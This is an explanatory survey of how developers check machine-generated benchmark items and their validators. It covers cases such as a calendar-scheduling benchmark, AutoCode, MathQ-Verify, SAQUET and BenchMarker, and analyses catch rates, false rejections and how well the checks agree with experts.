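These validators check answers to a task rather than the task itself, so the percentages don't carry over directly to validators of benchmark items. Reading a duration from a structured record is easier than recognising every acceptable way to repair a program, and a developer can use one item validator for thousands of items instead of having a model write a new one for each.

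The errors do carry over, because a feasibility check usually has an answer checker inside it. If the calendar's answer checker wrongly rejects every slot, the feasibility check will mark every item infeasible. If it wrongly rejects only a few slots, most items will still pass, but the check will throw out sound items that have few solutions. Those are the most constrained items, so the benchmark unintentionally becomes easier. An answer checker that doesn't check the buffer lets impossible items through.

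Reusing one validator for all 2,000 calendar items makes some errors easier to catch. A developer would soon notice if it rejected every item, and has good reason to read code that so many items depend on. But a subtle error in that code affects the whole benchmark.

The validator's code may also grade the answers. If the validator and the grader share a function that misreads the buffer, every accepted item will appear solvable when checked with the grader, and a model that follows the prompt correctly can still lose marks.

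### Testing the validator

Human-made validators have bugs too. Before testing any models, Yin and colleagues audited the validators from their source benchmarks and confirmed defects affecting 45 of the 267 tasks they had collected. They dropped all 37 tasks they had taken from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work. In 35 of these, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. In another, a test looked for a pop-up alert in a web browser, and if the browser failed to start, the validator recorded that there was no alert and passed the solution. The validator for the remaining task gave different verdicts on the same solution.

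Five more tasks, from a tool-call benchmark, had answer keys that conflicted with the rules on leaving out optional values. The remaining three came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of code-repair tasks. Their validator misread part of the test output and gave full credit when a report contained no tests, so a submission that changed nothing could pass.

Four of the audit's checks would also suit a validator of items:

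| Check | What Yin and colleagues did | Calendar equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Ran the validator on every case and compared its verdicts with labels assigned beforehand | Run the feasibility check on calendars that a person has already solved |
| Repeatability | Ran the same case again from the same starting state | Check that a calendar gets the same verdict twice |
| Trivial baselines | Confirmed that the cases expose validators that accept everything, reject everything or accept only the reference solution | Include feasible and infeasible calendars, and several valid slots for one calendar |
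| Mutation testing | Broke one rule in the validator and checked that some verdict changed | Delete the buffer rule and see whether any test fails |

When replay showed that a label and the validator disagreed, Yin and colleagues checked the task's requirements to decide which was wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that both are right, because they can share an error.

The trivial baselines and mutation testing measure the quality of the test cases. In the mutation example, a calendar where everyone is free all day would get the same verdict with or without the buffer rule. A calendar whose only shared window lasts exactly an hour would change from infeasible to feasible without the rule. If the tests contain nothing like the second calendar, they can't show that the buffer rule works. Yin and colleagues made 1,410 such changes to their validators, and their test cases detected every one.

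A developer can also mutate the answers. For *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of programming problems with formal specifications, a model wrote five plausible but flawed programs per problem. The developers kept only those that passed some tests and failed others, because a program that fails every test would be too easy to catch. They then checked that the specifications would reject the wrong outputs.

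Mutation testing can't detect a missing rule, because it only changes rules already in the validator. It can reveal that no test depends on the buffer rule, but only if the model wrote that rule in the first place. Automatically generated tests can have a similar weakness. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes a system whose specifications for 188 problems included seven wrong ones that a model judge had passed. Tests on generated inputs caught two of them. Some errors escaped because the test cases happened to satisfy the mistaken constraint.

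The program that runs the tests also needs checking. Sion and April's test runner called every test without arguments, so tests that needed arguments crashed, and the runner counted the crashes as failures. This bug accounted for 282 of the 323 tests they had at first classed as invalid. They discovered it after the model that wrote the programs refused to change correct code in response to these failures. They advise having the runner set aside a test it can't execute instead of reporting a failure.

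### AutoCode

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, rely on models to write most of the parts of a programming-contest problem. A program called the validator checks that each test input obeys the problem's limits. A generator produces the inputs, some of them designed to defeat slow or careless solutions. A checker compares a contestant's output with the reference answer. (In AutoCode, "generator" means the source of test inputs, not the model that writes the problem.)

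To build the validator, a model writes 40 example inputs, of which 10 are legal and 30 narrowly break a rule. For example, one problem asks for two perpendicular line segments of a minimum length inside a box. In a 4 by 4 box, a minimum of 5 is possible because the diagonal is about 5.66, but a minimum of 6 is not. The model then writes three versions of the validator, and the system keeps the one that classifies the most examples correctly. The system chooses among three checkers in much the same way.

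The same model writes the examples and the validators, so both could reflect the same misreading of a problem. As an outside check, Zhou and colleagues compared AutoCode's verdicts with the official ones on existing problems. Across 7,538 problems and about 196,000 human submissions, the verdicts matched 91.1% of the time, compared with 81.0% for the best earlier method. AutoCode passed 3.7% of the incorrect submissions and failed 14.1% of the correct ones, so it too was better at catching bad solutions than at accepting good ones.

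Zhou and colleagues used a later model, GPT-5, and model-written submissions on 720 newer problems. Agreement was 98.7%, with both error rates below 1.5%. Choosing among three versions contributed little, since without that step the share of correct submissions that failed rose only from 1.2% to 1.3% or 1.4%.

New problems have no official verdicts, so AutoCode compares two solutions. The model alters an existing problem, then writes a fast solution and a simple brute-force one that tries every possibility. The system keeps the problem only if the two solutions agree on every test that the brute-force one can finish. This step removed 27% of the problems and raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%.

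If the 27% is a share of all the problems, these figures give rough error rates for the filter. Of every 100 problems, 14 start with a wrong reference solution. The filter keeps 73, of which about four are still wrong, so it catches roughly 10 of the 14. It also discards about 17 of the 86 problems whose reference solution was right. That gives a catch rate near 70%, a false rejection rate near 20% and a precision of about 36%.

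Comparing the fast program's output with the brute-force program's is best at catching mistakes in the fast algorithm, because the brute-force program doesn't use it. The comparison is less likely to catch a misread problem statement, since the same model wrote both programs and could have made the same misreading in each.

Expert competitive programmers also rated the problems, judging 61.6% good enough for training language models and 3.2% good enough for the top international contests. The experts' quality ratings correlated well with one another (0.71), as did those of OpenAI's models o3 and GPT-4o (0.72), but the experts' ratings barely correlated with o3's (0.07). Comparing programs can show that a problem has a correct answer, but these two models did not help determine whether the problem was good.

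Other systems check their code against itself or against a known answer. In *AutoLogi* (2025), a model writes rules for judging answers to a logic puzzle and a program that searches for valid answers. The system then confirms that each puzzle has at least one valid answer. The search program is based on the rules, so a misread rule could affect both. *PuzzleClone* (2025) starts from a puzzle with a known answer and checks that its code reproduces that answer. This is better evidence that the code matches the original puzzle, though one example may not test every rule.

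### How much people changed the code in BenchAgents

Butt and colleagues measured how much BenchAgents' developers changed the model's checks during review. They counted the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's version into the final one, then divided by the maximum number of characters. A result of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means a complete rewrite.

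The distance for the verification code was 0.34 in the calendar set, or about 3,900 character edits, and 0.05 in the writing set, or about 300. The developers also edited the written plans for the checks, with distances of 0.41 for the calendar set and 0.15 for the writing set. Of the five calendar checks, the model proposed only consistency. The developers specified completeness, feasibility and constrainedness at the start and added clarity during review. Because both the developers and GPT-4o contributed to the calendar validator, its results aren't evidence of what GPT-4o could have written alone.

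Butt and colleagues think the calendar code needed more work because its logical conditions were harder to get right. Most of the writing set's checks are prompts, so its low figure doesn't mean they were more reliable. A developer can run the calendar code on a schedule and see that it missed a free slot, but there is no equally obvious test for a prompt that asks whether an article is possible.

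Edit distance is also a crude measure of how much was wrong. Renaming a variable throughout a program might change hundreds of characters without affecting any verdicts, while replacing "<" with ">" changes one character and can reverse every verdict.

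## Which properties need a language model to read the item?

A program can compare numbers and search schedules, but it can't determine how a competent reader would interpret a sentence. Checking clarity requires that judgment, as does checking whether most writing tasks are feasible. Completeness and consistency also require it once a model has reworded the structured record, because they then depend on whether the paraphrase is faithful to the record.

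A program would need a list of the meanings of "buffer" and a way to tell which differences matter before it could notice the two readings in the calendar prompt. Almost any sentence can be read in more than one way, but a second reading makes an item unclear only if it changes the correct answers. Butt and colleagues report that GPT-4o passed 99% of the calendar prompts and 84% of the writing prompts on clarity. If other calendar prompts describe the buffer in the same words as the published one, GPT-4o probably passed some that have two sets of correct answers.

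A developer can ban a few ambiguities in advance. For example, the task description for the writing set forbids the generator from writing conditions of the form "if X, do Y or Z", because a reader can't tell how to apply them. This works only for ambiguities that somebody has foreseen.

Paraphrases are hard to check with code because similar wording often doesn't indicate similar meaning. Suppose the record for a writing item contains the constraint "Do not mention overfitting". A prompt that says "Do not discuss overfitting" repeats three of the four words but is weaker, because it would allow an article to name overfitting in passing. "Leave overfitting out altogether" repeats only one word but means the same as the record. A program that counted shared words would score the weaker prompt higher.

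Checking whether constraints are feasible requires a language model when they rely on conventions. Among the sample constraints for a scientific article in the plan for the writing set, one puts the abstract at the beginning, and another requires the article to start with an introduction, followed by methods, results and discussion. A program that turned these sentences into ordering relations would find two things in first place and reject the item. A scientist would see no conflict, because an abstract normally comes before the introduction and isn't part of the sequence. But if the constraints put a definition of underfitting in the first sentence and a discussion of three remedies before the definition, no convention would resolve the contradiction.

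GPT-4o added constraints to each item one at a time, with the earlier ones in its prompt, but still wrote position constraints that contradicted order constraints. These two kinds were rarer than the others in the finished benchmark, probably because the feasibility check removed items for such contradictions. Whether that improved the benchmark depends on how many of the contradictions were real. On items that kept both kinds, even the best model satisfied them together less than 60% of the time, so either the combination is hard or the check missed some contradictions.

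### One direct question

The simplest model-based check shows a model the item and asks about one property. For clarity, the prompt might be:

> Read the task below. Could a careful reader understand it in two ways that lead to different correct answers? If so, describe both readings. Then answer CLEAR or UNCLEAR.

Asking the model for the two readings lets a person review them when it answers UNCLEAR. A prompt about completeness or consistency would also need to include the record.

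*CoDiQ* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator that repeatedly rewrites maths and coding questions to make them harder, and controls it by asking Qwen3-32B directly whether each new version is solvable. The prompt defines a solvable question as one that gives all the necessary information, has a clear objective and a determinable answer, and doesn't contradict itself. It also tells the model to consider whether "a reasonable person could solve the problem with the given information". The model returns a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, a short reason and a list of anything missing. The system keeps only the questions that the model judges solvable with high confidence.

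This takes one prompt and one call to the model, but a single verdict covers clarity, missing information and contradictions, and other considerations can influence it. In Peng and colleagues' worked example, the original question asks how many subsequences of a list of numbers (selections that keep the original order) have an odd sum. After three rewrites, a subsequence had to meet six conditions, including a sum that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. The check gave this version a solvability score of 0.65 and rejected it.

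Peng and colleagues defend the rejection, noting that a program would need about 1.8 billion steps for a list of 100,000 numbers and that the answer for a short list would almost always be zero. Those may be good reasons to drop the question, but it was solvable by the prompt's definition, because the six conditions are compatible and every list has a definite count. A developer who read only the verdict would look for a nonexistent contradiction between the conditions.

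### Splitting the item into conditions

Shen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step*, replace the single check with five narrower ones. Their procedure, MathQ-Verify, has a model split a maths question into atomic conditions (the smallest separate facts it states) and goals (what it asks for). The checks run in a fixed order and stop at the first failure.

The problem "A square has sides of length 5 and a perimeter of 30. Find its area." has three conditions (the shape is a square, its sides are 5, its perimeter is 30) and one goal (the area).

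| Stage | What the check asks | Result for the square | A version that would fail at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contaminated instructions | Is this a maths question, without stray instructions or a leaked answer? | Pass | "Please rewrite this problem: a square has sides of length 5…" |
| 2. Language errors | Are the words and symbols well formed? | Pass | "A square has sides of length √( and a perimeter of 20…" |
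| 3. Faulty single conditions | Is each condition possible by itself? | Pass | "A square has sides of length −5…" |
| 4. Conflicts between conditions | Can all the conditions hold together? | Fail: sides of 5 give a perimeter of 20 | The problem as written |
| 5. Missing conditions | Do the conditions determine every goal? | Not reached | "A rectangle has one side of length 5. Find its area." |

Checking for conflicts before stage 5 keeps the square problem from passing. A solver who uses the side gets an area of 25, and one who uses the perimeter gets 56.25, so the problem seems to contain enough information either way. A strict version of stage 5 would pass it, because contradictory conditions imply every conclusion in formal logic.

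The split can introduce errors. If the model omits the perimeter from its list, the remaining conditions are consistent and the problem passes. The split also affects which stage detects a fault. Shen and colleagues' guidelines for human annotators give an example of a faulty single condition, a number that is both an integer and between 2.5 and 2.8. A model that treated this as two conditions would find the fault at stage 4 instead. The item fails either way, but a developer who uses the stage labels to repair a generator would fix a different problem.

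Even the language stage requires judging what readers will understand. The same guidelines list "evn" for "even" as a failure, though most people would understand it and annotators are supposed to tolerate typos that don't impair understanding.

Shen and colleagues built a test set of 2,147 machine-written questions, and experts marked 848 of them as flawed. Conflicts between conditions accounted for 300 of these, more than any other stage. On this set, 12 of the 13 models they tried were more accurate with the staged procedure than with a direct question.

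A similar procedure could work for the writing items in BenchAgents. An item with ten constraints has 45 pairs, and a model could judge whether one article can satisfy both constraints in each pair. Checking pairs would still miss some contradictions. For example, any two of "A before B", "B before C" and "C before A" are compatible, but all three can't be true together. MathQ-Verify has the model check the whole set of conditions at once, which covers such cases but gives the model more to keep track of. Once a model has extracted the conditions, code can sometimes check them. For instance, a one-line program can check whether a square's perimeter is four times its side.

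A staged check finds only the defects its stages cover. *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) sorts flawed maths questions into four types: badly expressed, missing conditions, contradictory, and unrealistic, meaning that the solution violates common sense or a real-world limit. MathQ-Verify has no separate stage for unrealistic questions, so a problem about a child who cycles to school at 200 kilometres an hour could pass all five of its stages. This may be harmless in a test of arithmetic, but it matters if the benchmark tests whether models notice absurd results.

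### Three routes for 19 flaws

SAQUET is a toolkit that checks multiple-choice questions for 19 flaws that guides for exam writers warn against. Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, divide its methods into three groups. It checks for eight flaws with text rules that match visible patterns, and for five with language-processing tools that analyse grammar and the relations between words. For the other six, it uses such tools and a language model verifies the result.

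This question has a flaw for each route:

> A bird that cannot fly is an:
> (a) penguin
> (b) ostrich
> (c) eagle
> (d) none of the above

In a question that asks for a flightless bird, a text rule can find the option "none of the above" by searching for the phrase. A language-processing tool can detect that "an" fits "ostrich" and "eagle" but not "penguin", which lets a test-taker eliminate "penguin" without knowing anything about birds. The most serious flaw is that the question has two correct answers, because penguins and ostriches are both flightless. Detecting that flaw requires knowledge about birds that isn't in the wording or grammar, so SAQUET uses a language model for it.

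SAQUET uses a language model for some of the less serious flaws too. A program can easily find "always" and "never", which often give away a wrong option, but these words may be appropriate in a mathematical statement, so SAQUET also uses a language model to judge them. It checks for ambiguous wording, the flaw most closely related to clarity, using language-processing tools without a language model. Its agreement with experts on this flaw ranged from none to moderate depending on the subject.

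Some flaws depend on facts that aren't in the question's text. Two correct options are a defect if the test-taker must choose one, but not if the instructions say to select all that apply. An underscore may mark a blank to fill in or be part of some code. Moore and Diana also discuss questions generated from lecture videos. These questions can refer to a diagram on the screen, in which case they work only alongside the video. Moore and Diana recommend recording the format and the intended test-takers before running any checks, and allowing "not applicable" and "uncertain" as verdicts. For a benchmark item, the equivalent is to tell the judge which files and tools the solver will have.

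### Checking an item by solving it

Liang and colleagues required their human annotators to solve each question in full before judging it. A developer can require the same of a model, or skip the judgment and just check whether the model solves the question.

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) included this step in building Merlin-Bench, a set of 100 cases in which an AI agent has to prove a claim to a checking program. In one type of case, the agent claims that two networks have different structures. The program secretly picks one of them, shuffles its labels and asks which network it came from. The agent will be right every time if it can tell the networks apart, and will otherwise have to guess.

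Each case went through four steps:

1. A construction agent runs a reference solution, which the checking program should accept, and submits some invalid proofs, which it should reject.
2. A strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, receives the task, the reference solution and the hidden property that makes the case manageable. The case counts as feasible if the model completes the proof within 600 seconds.
3. Less capable models receive only the task. The case counts as difficult enough if at least one of them fails.
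4. A person reviews the reference solution, the record of the run and the earlier checks.

The difficulty step keeps items that the weaker models can't solve. Used alone, it would keep defective items along with hard ones, because every model fails an impossible case. The feasibility step removes impossible cases, but it can miss incomplete ones, because the reference solution may supply a detail that the task leaves out. For example, a calendar prompt might omit the five-minute buffer while the reference answer, Monday from 9:45 to 10:45, depends on it. A model that sees the answer can copy it and pass, although other solvers have no reason to leave the buffer. If a model succeeds after seeing only the task, that is better evidence that the text is complete.

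A model's failure to solve an item is much weaker evidence about the item's quality than its success. Shu and colleagues later ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the finished benchmark without the reference solutions, and it solved 62 of the 100 cases on average over three runs. People had checked all 100, and the same model had completed each one when it had the solution. If the developers had treated failure as a sign of a defect, they would have thrown out more than a third of a sound benchmark. In eight of the 40 cases that require several rounds of messages, GPT-5.6 Sol found the right method but failed for another reason.

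A model that judges whether a question is solvable without trying to solve it can make the same mistake. Three experts reviewed a sample of Peng and colleagues' questions and found that about 10% of the rejected ones were sound. These questions were too hard for Qwen3-32B, which had judged them unsolvable. Peng and colleagues call this the "Verifier Paradox". The check therefore discards some of the hardest valid items, which are the ones most worth keeping in a benchmark.

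Agreement between solvers is a more useful signal than failure. Gérard and colleagues (2026), whose results Moore and Diana review, flagged clinical pharmacology questions as possibly ambiguous when two models gave the same answer and it contradicted the key. This check caught 35% of the flawed questions and wrongly flagged 7% of the sound ones. Just over half of the flagged questions had a real problem, which is enough to justify expert review but not automatic deletion, since two models can share a misconception.

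Checking an open-ended writing item by solving it would mean asking a strong model to write the article, then testing the article against every constraint. In BenchAgents, a model does that testing, so a passing article would prove the item feasible only if the model graded it correctly.

### What to leave to code

*ToolLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates training examples for models that use software tools. Each example pairs a user's request with the tool calls that would fulfil it, and needs the same kinds of check as a benchmark item. A language model, Qwen-Max, judges whether the request and the calls make sense together. Fixed rules check the format and data types, and a parser looks for syntax errors, such as an unmatched bracket. If an example fails, the generator receives a description of the fault and can try again up to three times.

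The system plans which tools an example will use, writes a request that requires them, and then writes the tool calls. Among the examples that Zeng and colleagues kept, 18% needed at least one retry when writing the request and 7% when writing the calls. A fluent request can still omit a necessary value or imply an extra call. These faults are hard to detect with rules because finding them requires comparing the meaning of the request with the plan.

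To test the judge, Zeng and colleagues annotated 100 examples by hand, and Qwen-Max agreed with them on 94. In some of the disagreements, Qwen-Max accepted a call that gave a number with a fractional part to a tool that required an integer. A one-line type check catches this error every time. Asking a model as well adds no benefit and creates a chance that it will reject a valid number.

Another mistake was to accept the name of a different kind of place when the tool needed a city. A type check can't catch this, because both are strings. A list of cities would catch some cases, but "Luxembourg" is both a city and a country, and only the rest of the request shows which one the user means.

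If the checks on the calendar items were divided the same way, code would check the schedules and the model would need to read only the three sentences around them.

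## How well do model-based checks agree with experts?

Researchers test how reliable a model-based check is by having people label items as sound or defective, then comparing the model's labels with theirs. They have done this for the two BenchAgents benchmarks, for machine-written maths questions and for several sets of multiple-choice questions. The results vary widely, partly because models find some defects much more easily than others and partly because the usual measures of agreement can mislead.

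### Fifty items per benchmark

Butt and colleagues tested GPT-4o's checks on 50 calendar items and 50 writing items. They drew both samples before filtering, so the samples still contained items the checks would reject. Two people judged each item on every property GPT-4o checks, and an item counted as sound only if both passed it.

| Benchmark | Property | Accuracy | Wrong verdicts in 50 | Likely flags in 50 | Possible catch rate |
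|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Clarity | 0.96 | 2 | 1 | 0–33% |
| Calendar | Completeness | 0.90 | 5 | 2 | 0–29% |
| Calendar | Consistency | 0.86 | 7 | 2 | 0–22% |
| Writing | Clarity | 0.80 | 10 | 8 | 0–44% |
| Writing | Completeness | 0.96 | 2 | 3 | 60–100% |
| Writing | Consistency | 0.76 | 12 | 6 | 0–33% |
| Writing | Feasibility | 0.76 | 12 | 14 | 54–100% |

With only 50 items, the accuracy figures are imprecise. An accuracy of 0.76 means 38 correct verdicts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.63 to 0.86. For an accuracy of 0.86, the interval is about 0.74 to 0.93, so the difference between the two benchmarks on consistency could easily be due to chance.

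An appendix chart gives precision and recall, but these probably treat sound items as the positive class, so the last two columns of the table are estimates. The estimates assume that GPT-4o flagged items at the same rate in the sample as in the full set.

GPT-4o failed 4% of all the calendar items for consistency, which would be two in a sample of 50. An accuracy of 0.86 means that seven of the 50 verdicts were wrong. At most two of those errors can be sound items that GPT-4o flagged, so at least five are defective items that it passed. In the best case, both flags were right and all seven errors were misses, so GPT-4o caught two of nine defective items, or 22%. If it flagged four items in this sample instead of two, the best case would be four of 11, or 36%.

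The estimates indicate that GPT-4o probably missed most of the defects in five of the seven rows. This suggests that the checks are not reliable, although Butt and colleagues conclude from the accuracy figures that they are. On calendar consistency, a program that passed every item would have scored between 0.82 and 0.90, so GPT-4o's 0.86 may not have been an improvement.

The labelling rule, which required both annotators to pass an item, probably makes GPT-4o look somewhat worse than it was. If each annotator wrongly failed 5% of sound items, the rule would label nearly 10% of the sound items defective, or up to five in 50. But annotators can also pass defective items. They must have passed nearly all the calendar prompts for clarity to produce an accuracy of 0.96. If other prompts share the published one's ambiguity about the buffer, the annotators and GPT-4o both missed it, and the comparison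 counted that as agreement.

Butt and colleagues similarly tested GPT-4o as a grader of its own answers to 20 writing items. Its verdicts always matched the annotators' on whether an answer stayed on topic, but matched only 75% of the time on conditional constraints and 70% on constraints that apply a rule to every item in a list.

### Accuracy when defects are rare

Moore, Costello and colleagues (2024), in *An Automatic Question Usability Evaluation Toolkit*, tested SAQUET on 271 multiple-choice questions from five subjects. Experts had labelled each question for the 19 flaws the toolkit checks for, which gave 5,149 decisions. SAQUET matched the experts on 94.13% of them. But the experts had flagged a flaw in only 356 cases, so Moore and Diana calculate that a program that never flagged anything would score 93.09%.

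A lead of one percentage point makes SAQUET look almost useless, which is misleading too. The published totals are enough to reconstruct its errors:

| | SAQUET flags | SAQUET doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts flag | 265 | 91 | 356 |
| Experts don't flag | 211 | 4,582 | 4,793 |
| Total | 476 | 4,673 | 5,149 |

SAQUET caught 74% of the flaws. Its precision was 56%, so nearly half of its flags were false alarms.

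A developer deciding whether to keep a question needs a verdict on the whole question. Moore and colleagues followed earlier research in treating a question with two or more flaws as unacceptable. By that standard, SAQUET caught 92 of the 103 unacceptable questions (89%) but also rejected 56 of the 168 acceptable ones (33%).

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used a similar 19-rule rubric to test 23 language models as judges. It compared their judgments with 3,419 human labels on AI benchmark questions and 4,123 on university-level course questions. On the course questions, the open model Gemma-3 27B had an accuracy of 0.93, the same as a judge that never flagged anything. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate, was 0.03. F1 ignores the sound items that a check correctly accepts, so a judge that flags almost nothing scores close to zero.

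The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 of 0.66 on the benchmark questions and 0.39 on the course questions. It seems to have judged the course questions much worse, but F1 also depends on how common flaws are. The annotators had found flaws in about 26% of the benchmark decisions and only 7% or 8% of the course decisions. Gemini's error rates, worked out from its accuracy and F1, were similar on both:

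| | Benchmark questions | Course questions |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | about 67% | about 60% |
| False rejection rate | about 13% | about 12% |
| Precision | about 65% | about 29% |

Even with the same error rates as on the benchmark questions, Gemini's F1 would have dropped to about 0.41 on the course questions. Nearly all of the drop therefore comes from flaws being rarer in the course questions. The drop still matters to a developer, because most of Gemini's flags on those questions were false alarms.

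When defects are common, F1 can instead make a useful check look worse than flagging everything. Balepur and colleagues also had models search the web to judge whether a question already appeared online. Of the 229 questions sampled, 54% did, so flagging every question would give an F1 of 0.70. GPT-5 using Google scored only 0.68, although its accuracy of 0.71 was well above the 0.54 from flagging everything. Its precision was 0.86, but it caught only about 56% of the questions that were online. Balepur and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to Google's search API, which returned only some of the pages that people could find by hand.

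### Machine-written maths questions

ValiMath, the set of maths questions that Shen and colleagues used to test MathQ-Verify, has more thorough labels. They chose eight experts from about 150 candidates and trained them for a month. At least two experts judged each question independently and settled any disagreements together. About 40% of the questions are defective, so a check that passed everything would be only 60.5% accurate, which leaves more room for accuracy to distinguish between models.

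The published precision and recall are for sound questions, but they can be converted into catch rates and false rejection rates. "Direct" means the model judged the question in one step, and "staged" means it followed MathQ-Verify's five checks.

| Model | Catch rate, direct | Catch rate, staged | False rejections, direct | False rejections, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39% | 36% | 10% | 4% |
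| GPT-4o | 61% | 62% | 30% | 21% |
| o4-mini | 69% | 69% | 24% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 80% | 27% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 84% | 31% | 31% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56% | 76% | 22% | 20% |

The staged procedure made all six models more accurate, but for different reasons. OpenAI's o4-mini rejected fewer sound questions but caught no more defects than before, while DeepSeek-R1 caught many more defects but rejected just as many sound questions. Accuracy rose by about five points for both models, so a developer who saw only that figure wouldn't know which kind of error had become less common.

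Shen and colleagues also report each stage's accuracy on the whole set, but here too defects are rare. Only 171 questions have an impossible single condition as their labelled fault, so a check that never flagged one would be 92% accurate. Qwen2.5-72B scored highest at that stage, with 84%, even though it caught the fewest defects overall of the six models in the table. The labels also record only the earliest fault in each question, so a model that correctly flags a later fault may be marked wrong.

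An experiment that removed one stage at a time is more informative. When o4-mini skipped the check for language errors, it let through about 120 more defective questions, close to the 119 language errors in the set. Skipping the check for conflicts let through only about 40 more, although 300 questions contain conflicts. Other stages probably catch many of the same questions, so the small increase doesn't show how well the conflict check works by itself. The check for missing conditions was the least worthwhile, because without it o4-mini let through about 33 more defective questions but also kept about 37 more sound ones.

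### What voting changes

Shen and colleagues combined the staged verdicts of several models and varied how many models had to rate a question as sound before the system accepted it.

| Rule for accepting a question | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 passes it | 84% | 31% |
| At least two of three models pass it | 81% | 24% |
| Two models both pass it | 89% | 37% |
| Three models all pass it | 91% | 38% |
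| Five models all pass it | 94% | 49% |

Majority voting among three models caught slightly fewer defects than DeepSeek-R1 alone, but it rejected 92 fewer sound questions. Requiring unanimous approval caught more defects but also rejected many sound questions. Going from four models to five under this rule caught five more defective questions and rejected 36 more sound ones.

Combining models brings limited gains because they tend to miss the same defects. DeepSeek-R1 missed 137 defective questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 166. If their mistakes were independent, the two models would have had about 27 missed questions in common, but they had 95.

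### When a model helps choose the test set

A model also helped select the questions in ValiMath. Shen and colleagues began with 10,000 questions and expected fewer than 30% to be defective. To avoid paying experts to label so many sound questions, they had Qwen2.5-72B judge the questions directly. They then used its verdicts to choose about 4,000, aiming for three questions judged defective for every one judged sound.

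This kind of selection leaves out many of the defective questions the model misses and keeps many of the sound questions it wrongly flags. On the resulting set, the model's catch rate looks better than it would on unselected questions, and its false rejection rate looks worse. The rates for models that make similar mistakes are distorted in the same way, but to a lesser degree.

The size of the effect in ValiMath is unclear. The selection aimed for a set in which Qwen2.5-72B had passed only a quarter of the questions, but when the model judged the finished set directly, it passed about 79%. Either later steps changed the mix considerably or the model's verdicts changed between runs.

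BenchMarker's test set has a similar problem. Balepur and colleagues picked up to ten questions per benchmark that GPT-5 had flagged for a given flaw and up to ten that it hadn't. This ensured that rare flaws appeared in the sample, but it means the 26% flaw rate, and the F1 of 0.66 that depends on it, may not hold for ordinary benchmark questions.

### Which defects do models find?

Models agree most with experts on flaws that are visible in the wording. In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, Aydin, Coşkun and Hamal (2026) had three models judge 85 exam questions written by the faculty of a Turkish medical school. Three experts in medical education judged the same questions, and their majority verdict was the standard. The table shows Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

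| Flaw | Questions flagged by experts | Kappa, Claude Sonnet 4 | Kappa, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negatively worded question | 28 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Inconsistent numerical data | 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Absolute terms, such as "never" | 4 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Vague terms | 3 | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| Correct answer stands out | 14 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Options differ in structure | 8 | −0.07 | −0.02 |

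The experts and Gemini each flagged 14 questions in which the correct answer stood out, but only about three questions were on both lists. Matching totals are therefore poor evidence that a check works. The 0.66 for numerical data is also weak evidence, because it depends on a single question that the experts flagged.

The experts found at least one flaw in 50 of the 85 questions. Claude flagged 86% of those 50, Gemini 88%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 only 10%. Claude and Gemini also each flagged 12 of the 35 questions that the experts considered sound. Both models caught negative wording every time, and it affected 28 of the 50 flawed questions, which explains much of their high catch rates. Of the other 22, Claude flagged 15 and Gemini 16. Even these counts overstate how well the models agreed with the experts, because a question counted as caught if the model reported any flaw, including one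 the experts hadn't found.

Flaws that depend on a question's content are harder. In a dental study by Wu and colleagues (2026), which Moore and Diana review, GPT-4 looked for flaws in 43 defective questions. It found 12 of the 44 that two experts had identified:

| Flaw | Found by GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Duplicate question | 7 of 7 |
| Poor wrong options | 3 of 8 |
| Wrong or missing answer | 1 of 6 |
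| Off-topic question | 1 of 23 |

Over half of the flaws were off-topic questions, so the overall catch rate of 27% mostly reflects GPT-4's failure on that type. An off-topic question can be clear, and recognising it requires knowing what the exam should cover. The study included no sound questions, so it could not measure how often GPT-4 wrongly rejects them.

GPT-4 flagged too many questions when SAQUET used it to look for those with more than one correct answer. SAQUET flagged 64 and the experts flagged 12, with about ten in common. Moore and colleagues explain that GPT-4 often couldn't work out the correct answer. They also tried using GPT-4 to detect ambiguous wording and implausible wrong options, but it flagged so many acceptable questions that they went back to other language-processing tools for those two flaws.

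Checks that flag questions where the model disagrees with the answer key raise fewer false alarms but miss more problem questions. Gérard and colleagues' pharmacology check, which is of this kind, caught six of 17 problem questions and wrongly flagged five of 70 sound ones. Because there were only 17 problem questions, the 95% interval for the catch rate is wide, from about 17% to 59%.

Lombardi, Destere and colleagues (2026), in *Ambiguity Detection in Medical Exams via Large Language Models*, used disagreement among models as a sign of ambiguity. They gave 264 questions from French medical exams to four models and tagged a question as ambiguous if at least two models got it wrong in different ways. At least 171 questions, or 65%, received this tag, which is too many for the tag to help reviewers much in deciding what to check. They also asked the models directly whether each question was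 ambiguous, and added a second tag if at least two answered yes. This tag was much rarer, and no question from 2025 received it.

### How far experts agree with one another

Low agreement with experts can mean that the model is wrong, that the experts are inconsistent or that the property is poorly defined. Aydin and colleagues measured agreement among their three experts using Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. It was 0.75 for negative wording, 0.49 for inconsistent numbers, 0.28 for absolute terms and 0.24 for long or complex options. For several rarer or more subjective flaws, it was close to zero or negative.

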